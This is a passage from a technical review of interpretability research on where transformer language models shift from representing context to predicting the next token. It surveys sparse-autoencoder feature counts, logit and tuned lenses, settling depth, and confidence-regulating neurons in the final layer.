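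The evidence is weaker for Gemma-3-1B, the model in the study most closely related to Gemma-3-4B. With Google's SAEs, the average drop grew only from 0.010 to 0.043, and the effect was significant in 9 of 26 layers.

Early removals caused 4 to 16 times as much total disruption in the layers above as late ones did. Some of this difference is expected, because an early layer has more layers above it. In a model of 26 layers, a layer in the first quarter has on average about nine times as many layers above it as one in the last quarter. If the totals add up the disruption in every later layer, the number of later layers alone could explain the sevenfold difference in Gemma-2-2B with Google's SAEs, but not the sixteenfold difference with the other set.

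### From one layer to the next

Balcells and colleagues followed all kinds of latents through GPT-2 Small, using a much stricter criterion. They treated two latents in neighbouring layers as the same only if their activations correlated at 0.95 or higher over 10 million tokens. Some latents persist by this standard. For example, one that responds to the word "panic" has a near-identical counterpart in each of the first six layers.

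More than half of the latents in each layer had no counterpart in the next, and in the later layers the share rose to 80 per cent. Balcells and colleagues suggest that the early layers build up features for later use, after which the model drops them. They looked for the missing latents in the part of the vector that the next SAE had failed to reconstruct, and found no sign of them. The features may instead have split or merged.

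Cho and colleagues' figure of 16.0 per cent between layers 1 and 2 comes from the same dictionaries. The two results are compatible because a latent can keep roughly the same direction while the set of texts that activate it changes. But they show that a rate of turnover means little without the threshold used to measure it. The faster turnover in the later layers fits a change from context to prediction, but it would fit any other reorganisation equally well.

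The examples of *specialisation* are more relevant to Gemma-3-4B. In GPT-2 Small, one latent in layer 2 responds to "evidence" in court cases, economics and science, while a related latent in layer 4 responds only to evidence in court. Both latents describe the current text. If the same happens in Gemma-3-4B between layers 17 and 24, a more specific representation of the riddles' themes could account for part of the rise there. Balcells and colleagues give only individual examples, mostly from the lower half of a small model, so how often specialisation happens is unknown.

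### Different layers for different tokens

All these results describe averages over many tokens. Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*, asked which layer matters most for each prediction separately. They used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has 16 layers, and considered layers 3 to 11. For each token, they computed a score for every layer from the gradient of the log-probability of the actual next token:

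$$s_l=\nabla_{x^l}\log p(\text{next token})\cdot x^l$$

They then trained a single SAE on the vectors from whichever layer had the highest score.

Layer 11 had the highest score for the largest share of tokens, 17.8 per cent, followed by layer 3 with 15.4 per cent. Each layer in between accounted for about 8 to 10 per cent. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, sorted 100 of the latents by what activates them. For latents that respond to a meaning shared by different words, 74.7 per cent of the selected vectors came from layers 3 to 5. For latents that respond to punctuation, function words and similar patterns, only 25.5 per cent came from those layers and 40.1 per cent came from layers 9 to 11. These results conflict with the usual idea that lower layers deal with words and grammar and higher layers with meaning.

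Individual latents varied just as much. The strongest examples all came from layer 3 for a latent that responds to "act" and "acting", and from layer 11 for one that responds to "free", although both latents are tied to a single word.

Zeng and colleagues do not see this as evidence against average layer roles, since a layer can encode something without being the most relevant one for a given prediction. The results by type are also based on few latents. Most latents drew on a single layer, and of the 100 latents sampled to compare GPT-4o's labels with human ones, GPT-4o assigned only 6 to the context and discourse group.

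A deeper problem with the score is that a high value at layer 3 does not mean that the prediction was settled there. Zeng and colleagues present the score as an estimate of how much the log-probability would fall if the vector were set to zero. Mathematically, it is the rate at which the log-probability changes as the vector is lengthened without changing direction. Because the model normalises the vector before each step, lengthening it only gives its existing content more weight relative to what later layers add. No layers follow the top one, so the score there would be practically zero, even though that vector completely determines the prediction.

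The choice of layer also depends heavily on the criterion. RouteSAE, an earlier method that selects the layer whose vector is easiest to reconstruct, picked layer 3 for 99.4 per cent of tokens.

The shift probably still varies between tokens. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) gives a clearer example of this, mapping what each vector encodes in a transformer that processes sequences whose tokens form pairs and larger groups. At layer 5, the model "turns to the output", but only at some positions. The next token outweighs the current one at positions 7, 15, 23, 27 and 31. At positions 14 and 30, the coming pair accounts for 37 and 51 per cent, against 9 and 8 per cent for the pair just completed. At positions 2, 4, 8 and 18, the layer still mainly encodes groups that are already complete.

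Such differences would affect how to interpret the Gemma-3-4B curve. If all the latents for a given noun appeared at a single layer, and the nouns were spread evenly across layers 17 to 24, the total count would rise steadily over those layers even though the change for each noun was sudden. Plotting the count separately for each of the 426 nouns would distinguish this from a gradual change shared by all nouns.

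### Where each measure places the change

The measurements that point to a particular depth put the change between the middle of the model and about two thirds of the way up, close to the rise in Gemma-3-4B. This makes it unlikely that the rise is due purely to the riddles or the SAEs. However, the measurements do not locate the same event, since a neuron can start to favour certain words in a layer where changing the input would still change the answer.

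| Measure | Model | Depth at which prediction takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the current and next token (Voita and colleagues) | Six-layer language models | Gradual change from bottom to top |
| Neurons that promote a set of tokens (Gurnee and colleagues) | GPT-2 Medium, Pythia | Increasingly common from about 50% |
| Latents active before particular nouns (Chlapanis and colleagues) | Gemma-3-4B | Steep rise from 53% to 74% |
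| Changing the input or the prediction (Haim and McNamee) | Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B | About 67% |
| Removing single-word latents (Cho and colleagues) | Gemma-2-2B | Gradual increase, with the largest effect in the last quarter |
| Highest-scoring layer for each token (Zeng and colleagues) | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | No common depth |

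## When the next word becomes readable

Few of the measures so far follow a particular word through the layers, but a lens can. We can apply it to the vector at "a" in the birthday riddle after every layer to rank the possible next words, then find the layer where "surprise" first ranks top. That layer depends a good deal on the lens.

### Why the logit lens misreads early layers

The model's real output depends on the vector after layer $l$ plus everything the later layers add to it. If $u^k$ is what layer $k$ adds, the logits are

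$$z = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}\Big(x^{l} + \sum_{k=l+1}^{L} u^{k}\Big).$$

The logit lens drops the sum of the later layers' additions. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) points out two problems with this. First, the additions may not average out to zero. If the upper layers add much the same vector whatever the text, the model can rely on it as a constant, but the logit lens leaves it out. Second, different layers may represent the same information in different directions, which is called *representational drift*. The unembedding matrix fits the directions of the last layer, so it can misinterpret a vector from a lower one.

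In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens produced no interpretable predictions before layer 21. Belrose and colleagues also averaged the lens's probabilities over many texts and compared them with the average of the model's final predictions. For most layers the two averages differed by 4 to 5 bits, so the lens typically underestimated the probability of tokens the model favours by a factor of 16 to 32. By the same measure, the final predictions of Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differ by only 0.0068 bits.

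In two other models, BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers. At "a", such a lens would return "a". Leftover information about the current word then looks like a prediction of the next word, as it can in the decoder test when a model has tied embeddings.

### A learned correction for each layer

The *tuned lens* of Belrose and colleagues inserts a correction before the output step:

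$$p^{\,l} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_l\,x^{l} + b_l)\right)$$

The vector $b_l$ approximates the constant part of the missing layers, and the matrix $A_l$ converts the directions of layer $l$ into those of the last layer. Training adjusts only $A_l$ and $b_l$, separately for each layer, to bring the lens's prediction as close as possible to the model's final prediction. Because the target is the model's output rather than the true next word, training does not reward the lens for predicting text better than the model does.

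The correction substantially reduced the bias and gave better predictions than the logit lens in all the model families Belrose and colleagues tried. The predictions also tended to improve smoothly from layer to layer. To check that the corrected lens relied on information the model uses, they erased the directions that most affected the lens at layer 18 of Pythia-410M. The effects on the lens and on the model's output had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but little effect on the model.

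The tuned lens can find words that the logit lens misses because they are there in another form, but its learned correction can also show a word that the model has not yet worked out. Barez and colleagues note that the tuned lens mainly shows what the model is likely to predict rather than what it is computing at that layer, and that it skips intermediate steps more than the logit lens does. The birthday riddle shows how this could happen. Since "party" often follows talk of birthdays, training can make $A_l$ turn the direction for "birthday" straight into a higher score for "party". The lens would then rank "party" highly at a layer where the model has represented only the topic.

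### Common words come first

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) applied the tuned lens to GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B. They cut off Wikipedia passages at random points and recorded the top-ranked next token after each layer. They sorted these tokens into four buckets by frequency in English Wikipedia. The ten most frequent tokens make up about a quarter of the text, the next 90 and the next 900 make up roughly a fifth each, and the remaining tens of thousands make up 35 to 40 per cent.

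After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75 per cent of the top guesses were among the ten most frequent tokens, compared with 33 per cent at the output. The share of guesses from the rarest bucket rose from about 10 per cent in the early layers to about 40 per cent at the end. The pattern was similar in the other three models.

In Pythia-6.9B, almost 80 per cent of first-layer guesses in the most frequent bucket differed from the final prediction, as did nearly all of those in the rarest bucket. Guesses from deeper layers differed from the final prediction less often.

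Gupta and colleagues call this pattern "Guess-then-Refine". They argue that early layers have gathered little context, so the best available strategy is to rely on word frequencies. But "guess" may overstate what these layers do, because a lens that extracted no information from the vector would still rank the most common token, "the", first on every passage, even though it makes up only 4 to 5 per cent of the text. A high share of common tokens therefore mostly indicates that the layer holds little specific information about the next word.

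The pattern could also have come from the lens's training, because common tokens weigh most in its loss. Gupta and colleagues retrained the lens for Pythia-6.9B with the weight of "the" cut by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most frequent top guess in the early layers, so the loss is unlikely to explain the pattern. The choice of lens matters far more. With the logit lens, most of the early guesses came from the rarest bucket. That bucket contains nearly the whole vocabulary, so a lens that picked tokens almost arbitrarily would usually pick from it.

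A first-layer guess that matches the final prediction may not be a sign of early prediction, because a lens that always returned "the" would be right whenever the model's final prediction was "the". If 75 per cent of first-layer guesses are very common tokens and about a fifth of those match the final prediction, then the eventual word is already the top guess after one layer in about 15 per cent of passages. That is nearly half of the passages where the model ends up predicting a very common token.

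### Different words and tasks

Gupta and colleagues also recorded the layer at which the eventual word first reached the top of the ranking. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, which both have 32 layers, determiners such as "the" reached it at around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives reached it at about layer 20. Function words are also the most frequent words, so this difference may again reflect frequency rather than grammar.

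The Gemma-3-4B riddles all end in nouns, so their feature counts apply to the slow group. Layer 20 of 32 is 62 per cent of the way through the model, which is within the range where those counts rise. The agreement is encouraging but loose, because Wikipedia passages are harder to complete than riddles written to have an obvious answer.

The result for factual recall was less expected. When Pythia-6.9B correctly recalled a one-token answer, that token first became the top prediction at about layer 15. For three-token answers, the first token became the top prediction at about layer 27, the second at layer 20 and the third at layer 12. The later tokens come sooner because the earlier ones make them easier to predict, as "New York" does for "City". The first token's lateness is harder to explain. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the model has to anticipate the rest of the answer. A simpler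 possibility is that names split into several tokens tend to be rarer. When the models recalled wrong answers, the first token of a multi-token answer took no more layers than a one-token answer.

In tasks with fixed options, such as the multiple-choice exam MMLU, the valid options rose to the top ranks within roughly the first half of the model, and the later layers determined which one came first. Pythia-6.9B tended to rank "A" highest in the middle layers, and in sentiment classification "positive" stayed ahead on average until the last layer. In three models, swapping vectors between two tasks put the boundary between these two phases close to where the lens put it. In Llama3-8B, the lens put the boundary too late because "neutral", which was not an option, ranked highly in the middle layers.

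Chlapanis and colleagues proposed this order for Gemma-3-4B, with a category first and a particular word later. But here the prompt contained four solved examples, so the model could pick up the list of options from the text, which it couldn't do with a riddle.

### When the top word stops changing

A word can reach the top of the ranking and lose its place again. *Settling depth* measures where it comes top for good. Let $\hat v^{\,l}$ be the top-ranked token after layer $l$, with layers numbered from 0 to $L-1$. The settling layer is

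$$l^{*} = \min\{\,l : \hat v^{\,k} = \hat v^{\,L-1}\ \text{for all } k \ge l\,\},$$

and the settling depth is $l^{*}/(L-1)$, which runs from 0 to 1. Here are invented ranks for two words of the birthday riddle in a model with ten layers:

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank of "a" after "planned" | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
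| Rank of "surprise" after "a" | 9,000 | 7,500 | 2,100 | 600 | 90 | 12 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

"A" first reaches the top rank at layer 1 but settles there at layer 3, a depth of 0.33. "Surprise" first reaches the top rank at layer 6 and settles at layer 8, a depth of 0.89. By layer 5, "surprise" has already overtaken thousands of other words, but a measure based only on the top rank doesn't capture this rise.

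*Looking Beyond The Top-1* (Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers. In one text, the model predicted "artist" after both "wanted" and "the", but the prediction settled at layer 25 after "wanted" and at layer 40 after "the". The layer at which a prediction settles therefore depends on the context as well as the predicted word.

Hu (2026), in *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, measured settling depth in six open models with 7 to 21 billion parameters. The share of tokens that settled in the top quarter of the depth range ranged from 33 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B to 85 per cent in gpt-oss-20B, and exceeded half in five of the six models. The median depth for gpt-oss-20B was 0.87, which corresponds to layer 20 when the last layer is 23. In Hu's measurements, the predictions narrowed to fewer candidates around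 the middle of the stack, before the top token settled.

The next word probably becomes readable earlier than these values indicate, because Hu used the logit lens, which can miss a word in the lower layers. Each model also continued only nine prompts, always choosing its most probable token, and some models got stuck in loops. In one run of 2,048 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B used only 45 different ones. A model in a loop can copy what it wrote before, so the low figure for Llama may be partly due to repetition.

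Copying does seem to make a prediction settle in an earlier layer. In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) used a looser criterion for settling, the first layer at which the lens's whole distribution comes close to the final one. In an answer written by the 36-layer gpt-oss-120B, words like "and" and "is" often met this criterion in fairly low layers, while tokens after "+" or "=" met it in much higher ones. The answer, "13", also needed many layers at first, but fewer once it had appeared in the text.

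Belrose and colleagues found another link between depth and difficulty. When they applied the tuned lens to Pythia-12B, answers that settled at deeper layers tended to be those the model had fixed on later in training. The correlation was positive in all 11 tasks for which they reported it, ranging from 0.16 to 0.66. With the logit lens it ranged from −0.34 to 0.62, which is a good reason to prefer the tuned lens for this purpose.

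Even so, settling doesn't necessarily mark a decision. Lioubashevski and colleagues found that the top-ranked token tends to settle first, then the second, then the third, and that this order appears even in an untrained GPT2-XL, whose random weights give it no learned basis for a decision. A likely reason is that the gaps between neighbouring scores tend to be widest at the top of a ranking, so small changes in later layers are less likely to swap the first and second tokens than the fourth and fifth.

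The result also depends on how much of the prediction one compares. *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* (Wei, Du and colleagues, 2026) compares the complete list of logits at each layer with the final list. In gpt-oss-20B, the two were already similar in the early layers, although Hu found that predictions settled latest in this model. The list has about 201,000 entries, so it can closely match the final list while the top candidates are still changing order.

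In Llama3-8B and the Qwen models, the readings stayed unlike the final output through most of the layers and became much more similar near the end. In the older Llama2-7B, they changed earlier and more smoothly. Wei and colleagues stopped each model at the first layer whose logits were close enough to the final ones, which they had computed in advance. On MMLU, Llama2-7B could skip 4.7 per cent of its layers without losing more than five percentage points of accuracy, while Llama3-8B could skip only 0.2 per cent. Wei and colleagues used the plain output step at every layer, so the earlier layers may look unlike the final output partly because they hold information that the unembedding matrix can't decode.

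### An equal improvement at every layer

A quite different picture comes from the *law of equi-learning*, which researchers first posted in 2024. It holds that each layer improves the prediction of the next token by roughly the same factor. To test it, they fitted a separate linear regression at each layer, which predicts the next token's *number* in the vocabulary from the vector. If $x$ is that number, $\hat x_l$ the regression's estimate at layer $l$ and $\bar x$ the average, the *prediction residual* is the share of variance left unexplained:

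$$\mathrm{PR}_l = \frac{\sum (x-\hat x_l)^2}{\sum (x-\bar x)^2}, \qquad \mathrm{PR}_l \approx \rho^{\,l-1}\,\mathrm{PR}_1$$

With a $\rho$ of 0.96, for example, the residual would halve every 17 layers. In a model of 34 layers, it might fall from 1 to 0.5 in the lower half and from 0.5 to 0.25 in the upper half. The lower layers would then reduce the residual by twice as much as the upper layers, which seems hard to reconcile with a model that starts predicting the next word only halfway up.

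The law predicts that a plot of the logarithm of the residual against the layer number will be a straight line. In 20 models, including two families that are not transformers, the correlation was between −0.984 and −0.997. These figures come from whichever of eight text collections suited each model best, and the weakest correlation on any collection was −0.85. A correlation this strong does not require a straight line. It would still be about −0.986 if each layer in the upper half reduced the logarithm by twice as much as each layer in the lower half.

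A bigger problem is that the regression predicts the next token's number in the tokenizer's vocabulary. The usual tokenizers tend to give low numbers to common fragments and high numbers to rare ones, so the residual partly measures how well a layer predicts the *frequency* of the next token. If "surprise" were number 5,000 and "invoice" number 5,001, confusing them would barely increase the residual. When the researchers shuffled the numbers, the residual still declined with depth, but the law was no longer clear. The same happened when they used a standard measure of how well the vectors for different next tokens separate. The equal steps therefore don't establish that every layer contributes equally to predicting *which* word comes next.

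*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) later offered some indirect support. It reports that in small trained networks, each layer turns the vector by roughly the same angle, and that most layers of large language models behave similarly for most data. The changes made by successive layers are nearly at right angles to each other, which does not fit a vector moving steadily along one smooth path. But the angle measures how far the vector moves, and a layer could turn it a long way without improving the prediction.

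### One process, several curves

A single process can produce equal steps, early guesses of common words and a steep rise in feature counts. Suppose that in a ten-layer model, each layer multiplies the odds of "surprise" against its strongest rival, the common word "new", by about 2.7. Suppose also that the direction for "surprise" gains 0.1 in strength per layer, and that an SAE latent for it is active when that strength is above 0.45.

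| Layer | Odds of "surprise" against "new" | Top guess | Strength of the direction | Latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | "new" | 0.2 | Off |
| 4 | 0.08 | "new" | 0.4 | Off |
| 5 | 0.22 | "new" | 0.5 | On |
| 6 | 0.61 | "new" | 0.6 | On |
| 7 | 1.65 | "surprise" | 0.7 | On |
| 10 | 33 | "surprise" | 1.0 | On |

A common word appears to rank highest in the first layers, the latent switches on at layer 5, and the top guess changes at layer 7, even though nothing special happens at any layer. If hundreds of nouns followed a similar course, the number of active latents would rise sharply around layer 5.

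Llama-3-8B is a real example of this disagreement. Its prediction residual follows the equal-factor law closely, with a correlation of −0.993. With the tuned lens, nouns and verbs first rank top at around layer 20 of 32. Wei and colleagues found that its logits stay unlike the final ones until near the last layer. These differences are unsurprising, because the regression estimates only one number, the tuned lens has to rank the right word above every other, and the plain output step is applied to vectors it does not fit.

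A smooth average can also hide sudden changes in individual predictions. The feature count, for example, might rise steadily on average but suddenly for each noun. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) reports that the average error falls smoothly during training, but the error on a given token drops mostly within a short period, at a different time for different tokens.

The patterns are compatible, but this doesn't show that the equal-step account holds for Gemma-3-4B. One could test it by training a tuned lens for that model and recording, for each of the 426 nouns, the layer at which the noun first becomes the top prediction in its riddles and the layer at which its specific features appear. If the two layers are correlated across nouns, the feature count tracks something about the next word. If the features appear at the same layers regardless of when the noun becomes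 readable, they more likely reflect the riddles or the SAEs.

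## The sudden change in the last layer

The number of candidate features jumps in the last layer of Gemma-3-4B, while the number of specific features stays at about 3,500. Candidate features are latents active before at least five nouns of one category. Chlapanis and colleagues suggest that they reflect decisions about the category of the next word, but the jump could have several other causes.

### How one count can jump alone

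Take 1,000 imaginary latents for social situations and the 102 social nouns in the study. Suppose that each latent has a 3 per cent chance of a non-zero median for any given noun, independently of the other nouns. One success makes it a specific feature and five make it a candidate. The table compares this with a 6 per cent chance:

| Chance per noun | Specific features | Candidate features |
|---|---|---|
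| 3% | 955 | 192 |
| 6% | 998 | 739 |

Doubling the chance adds almost 550 candidates but only 43 specific features, because nearly all the latents had already passed the lower threshold. A moderate change in how widely latents respond can therefore look like a sudden step.

The size of the step could also reveal a missing setting. With an L0 of 10, at most about 20 latents can count for one noun, which allows 8,520 pairs of a latent and a noun. If $x$ of the 3,500 specific features are candidates, they need at least five nouns each and the others at least one:

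$$5x + (3{,}500 - x) \le 8{,}520, \qquad x \le 1{,}255$$

More than 1,255 candidates in the last layer would thus be strong evidence that the SAEs had the larger L0.

A candidate does not have to be selective for its category, so a latent that is active before all 426 nouns qualifies in all four categories.

### Four possible causes

A latent in the last layer can affect the model's predictions only through the logits, which limits what the added candidates could be doing.

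| Possible cause | What the added candidates should look like |
|---|---|
| The layer spreads probability over similar words | Each raises the logits of several related nouns, mostly in one category |
| The layer adjusts confidence or suppresses rivals | Confidence latents are active in all categories, and suppression latents lower a group of related nouns |
| The layer removes a large component of the vector | They represent properties that the component had crowded out of the SAE's reconstruction |
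| The SAE behaves differently | They come with a change in L0 or reconstruction error |

Chlapanis and colleagues link the candidates to the riddle's theme and context, which they designed their selection to find. But theme alone doesn't explain the sudden change well, because the words that set the theme are in the riddle from the start, and by the last layer no attention head can still use a summary of them.

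Their hypothesis is more plausible as a claim about the output. After "they have planned a", other possible next words might include "party", "celebration" and "trip", and the final vector has to give each of them some probability. A latent that raises the probability of all these words would be active before several nouns in the same category, even if their riddles had little else in common. A weaker effect for the abstract nouns would suggest that theme is the cause, as it would for the rise in specific features.

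### The last feed-forward network of GPT-2 Small

The most detailed study of a final layer is Balogh's *Darkness Visible* (2026), which analysed the last feed-forward network of GPT-2 Small, a much smaller and older model with 124 million parameters and 12 layers, numbered 0 to 11. Balogh divided the network's 3,072 neurons into groups and calculated what each group added to the residual stream, without changing any weights. On 512,000 tokens from Wikipedia, these contributions summed almost exactly to the network's real output.

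Balogh names 27 of the neurons. Seven *consensus neurons* are each active on 79 to 91 per cent of tokens and respond to signs of ordinary prose, such as a clause that continues. The other 20 form what Balogh calls an exception handler for the 11.3 per cent of tokens where one particular neuron is strongly active. Five raise the scores of function words such as "the" and "in", ten lower the scores of wrong candidates, and five detect boundaries between clauses or paragraphs.

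The number of active consensus neurons predicts how the whole network changes the probability of the next token:

| Active consensus neurons | Tokens | Average change in probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 206 | +18.7 |
| 2 | 3,051 | +4.5 |
| 4 | 12,617 | +1.4 |
| 5 | 34,155 | −0.4 |
| 7 | 77,950 | −2.0 |

Prediction is hard at tokens where no consensus neurons are active, which are often paragraph breaks or rare word fragments. Before the network acts, the model gives its top guess an average probability of only 5.7 per cent at these tokens, compared with 24.9 per cent where all seven consensus neurons are active, mostly at punctuation and function words.

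Balogh overstates the case in calling the network counterproductive when five or more consensus neurons are active, as they are for 89 per cent of the tokens. With all seven active, the network moved 7,674 tokens into first place and only 3,530 out of it, so accuracy improved. An earlier paper, *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (Balogh, 2026), also found that removing the network in these cases raised *perplexity* by 10.1 per cent, compared with 43.3 per cent where consensus broke down. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities that a model gives to the actual next tokens, so lower is better.

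The two results are compatible because perplexity heavily penalises confident mistakes. Suppose the network lowers the probability of one correct token from 0.9 to 0.8 and raises another's from 0.01 to 0.05. The average probability falls from 0.455 to 0.425, but perplexity improves from about 10.5 to 5. A layer that makes a model less confident can therefore improve perplexity even if it lowers the average probability of the correct token.

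The named neurons also account for little of the network's effect. Removing all 20 neurons of the exception handler raised perplexity by 2.1 per cent, and removing only the ten that suppress candidates raised it by 1.3 per cent. The five function-word neurons supplied 54 per cent of the output's length in the exceptional cases, yet removing them raised perplexity by only 0.2 per cent. Most of the useful effect must come from the roughly 3,040 neurons that Balogh could not interpret individually.

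In a test with 160 factual prompts, the ten tokens that scored highest from these remaining neurons' contributions included the right answer only 18 times. Balogh concludes that the network mostly amplifies or weakens predictions that attention has already assembled.

Balogh also argues that only the last layer has such an organised group of neurons, but the comparison with other layers does not show this. Some of the last layer's function-word neurons are active on almost exactly the same tokens, with an overlap of up to 0.998 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the highest overlap found in any other layer was 0.384. However, the figures for the other layers come only from an automatic search, which found an overlap of just 0.123 in the last layer and so evidently misses such groups. The earlier paper had described a similar organisation developing gradually from layer 7 to layer 11.

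Balogh also measured how often each layer's top guess matched the actual next token. The gains below are averages per layer, in percentage points, and include the effect of attention:

| Layers | Gain with the logit lens | Gain with the tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 5–6 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| 7–9 | 6.2 | 5.3 |
| 10 | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| 11 (last) | 4.6 | 1.7 |

With both lenses, the largest gains occur in layers 7 to 9. The last layer's gain is smaller with the tuned lens, probably because its corrections already improve the readings from earlier layers. Individual words rank first at different depths. After "Abraham", the word "Lincoln" already ranked first at the output of layer 0, and the last feed-forward network slightly lowered its probability. In a prompt about the speed of light, "second" ranked first only in the last layer.

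If Gemma-3-4B is similar, its last layer changes the top word in few of the riddles, which are easy by design. The sudden change in candidates would then mostly reflect changes in the rest of the distribution or in the model's confidence.

### Less confidence in the same word

Four of the neurons in Balogh's exception handler had appeared in an earlier study. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, investigated *entropy neurons*, which change how widely a model spreads its probabilities but hardly change their ranking. They work through the final normalisation. In the version that Llama and Gemma use, the logits are

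$$z = W_U\left(\gamma \odot \frac{x}{\mathrm{rms}(x)}\right),$$

where $\mathrm{rms}(x)$ is the root mean square of the vector's coordinates and $\gamma$ is a learned scale for each coordinate. GPT-2 also subtracts the average coordinate first.

The unembedding matrix of GPT-2 Small maps about a dozen of its 768 dimensions to almost nothing. Entropy neurons write almost entirely to these dimensions. This makes the vector longer without directly favouring any word, and the normalisation then shrinks its other components.

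The logits of 3, 1 and 0 for "bone", "own" and "head" gave probabilities of about 84, 11 and 4 per cent. If the final vector has a length of 10, adding a component of length 11.2 at right angles to it increases the length to 15. If the unembedding matrix maps that component to zero, normalising the longer vector reduces the logits by a third, to 2, 0.67 and 0. The probabilities become about 71, 19 and 10 per cent, in the same order.

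Stolfo and colleagues confirmed this by setting a neuron's activation to its average, once letting the normalisation's scaling change in response and once holding it fixed. The two effects did not differ significantly for 100 random neurons in GPT-2 Small, but they differed substantially for six entropy neurons. The strongest of the six slightly worsened the model's correct predictions but made its confident mistakes less severe. In repeated text, capping this neuron's activation reduced the entropy of the prediction, a measure of its spread, by up to 70 per cent.

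This casts doubt on some of Balogh's labels. Balogh labels two of the shared neurons as pushing towards function words and the other two as suppressing wrong candidates. If these neurons write mainly in directions that have little effect on the logits through the unembedding matrix, the tokens that those directions favour are a poor guide to what the neurons do.

Entropy neurons appear to be weaker in Gemma. The change in scaling accounted for about 80 per cent of their effect in GPT-2 Small and Llama2-7B, but only 30 to 40 per cent in Gemma-2B, a first-generation Gemma model. Gemma 3 also normalises the output of each feed-forward network before adding it to the stream, which limits how much length any one neuron can contribute.

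Stolfo and colleagues also found *token frequency neurons*, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. An SAE latent that captured either kind of adjustment might be active before nouns of every category.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removed normalisation from GPT-2 models by replacing its variable scaling with a fixed one, step by step, while briefly training the models further. The average loss on filtered test text rose by only 0.03 to 0.1, so the models predicted words almost as well without normalisation. But GPT-2 Medium became overconfident, with its average entropy falling from 2.86 to 2.53. Its three main entropy neurons also stopped affecting the loss, which suggests that they depend on normalisation. Baroni and colleagues suspect that other changes added to the overconfidence.

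Confidence also changes before the last layer. *Calibration Across Layers* (Joshi, Ahmad and Modi, 2025) found that several open models corrected their confidence on MMLU questions across the upper layers, after they had become certain of an answer. This would fit a gradual rise in candidates better than a sudden one at a single layer.

Suppression fits the sudden change more closely, because the suppression neurons that Gurnee and colleagues described also become common suddenly at the very end of the model. These neurons are often active just before the words they suppress, so a latent that suppresses social nouns could pass the candidate test for them.

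### Large components in the vector

The last layers may also remove massive activations. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes how early layers add these extreme values and one or a few late layers cancel them by adding their negatives. But in a standard transformer that *Multi-Gate Residuals* (2026) uses for comparison, the largest values kept rising until just before the output.

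Removing such a component might change an SAE's latents much more than it changes the model's computation. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) points out that each layer normalises its input, so its output depends far more on the vector's direction than on its length. But Gemma's SAEs take the vector as input before this normalisation. McDougall and colleagues divided each layer's training vectors by a single constant to make their average squared length one. This evens out differences in length between layers, but not between tokens within a layer.

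The SAE's training would partly counteract a change in scale. Instead of a fixed penalty for each active latent, McDougall and colleagues used one that pulls their number towards a target $L_0^\star$:

$$\lambda\,\frac{2}{L_0^\star}\left(\lVert f(x)\rVert_0 - L_0^\star\right)^2$$

If a large component disappeared, the other directions would account for more of the vector. The penalty would keep the total number of active latents close to the target, but different latents could be active. Those that had rebuilt the large component would no longer be needed, leaving room for latents that represent broad groups of words. This could explain the step only if the component were large at the end of the riddles and disappeared in exactly the last layer. Massive activations, however, often occur at the first token.

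### Which cause fits best

The change most likely occurs because latents in the last layer are more closely tied to the output, and some of them raise or lower groups of similar nouns together. This would be expected from the layer's position, and it agrees with the late shift towards suppression neurons and the high share of latents in Llama's last layer that pass Liu and Deng's decoder test. General adjustments of confidence are a less likely explanation because they also occur in earlier layers, and the neurons known to make them seem less effective in Gemma.

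But none of this evidence comes from the last layer of Gemma 3, so the SAE remains a serious alternative explanation. A higher L0 would normally increase both counts, but it could leave the number of specific features nearly unchanged if most latents that respond to the riddles at all had already passed for one noun. McDougall and colleagues illustrate the trade-off between L0 and reconstruction error only for SAEs in the middle of a model. They trained SAEs with different random seeds at only four layers of Gemma-3-4B, none of them the last.

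A few measurements would separate the causes:

| Measurement | What it would show |
|---|---|
| L0 and reconstruction error at the end of the riddles, in the last two layers | An abrupt change in either would point to the SAE |
| Overlap between the candidates of the four categories | Shared latents would suggest confidence or scale, and separate ones groups of similar words |
| Effect of each candidate on the logits of its own nouns | An increase would suggest spreading probability, and a decrease suppression |
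| Counts before and after the final normalisation | A step that disappears afterwards would point to the length of the vectors |
| The same counts in Gemma-3-12B | A step in its last layer too would make an accident of one SAE unlikely |

L0 and reconstruction error should be measured first, because the published SAEs are enough to do so. The effect on the logits is also easy to calculate, because no layers follow, but the calculation has to update the normalisation's scaling. When Baroni and colleagues held that scaling fixed to estimate the direct effects of GPT-2 Small's attention heads, the average error was 49 per cent of the average effect.

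A fair comparison of feature counts before and after normalisation needs new SAEs trained on normalised vectors, because an SAE trained on raw vectors has thresholds suited to their lengths. The test would also apply the final normalisation to the second-to-last layer, which the model itself does not do, and check whether the sudden change in counts between the two layers remains.

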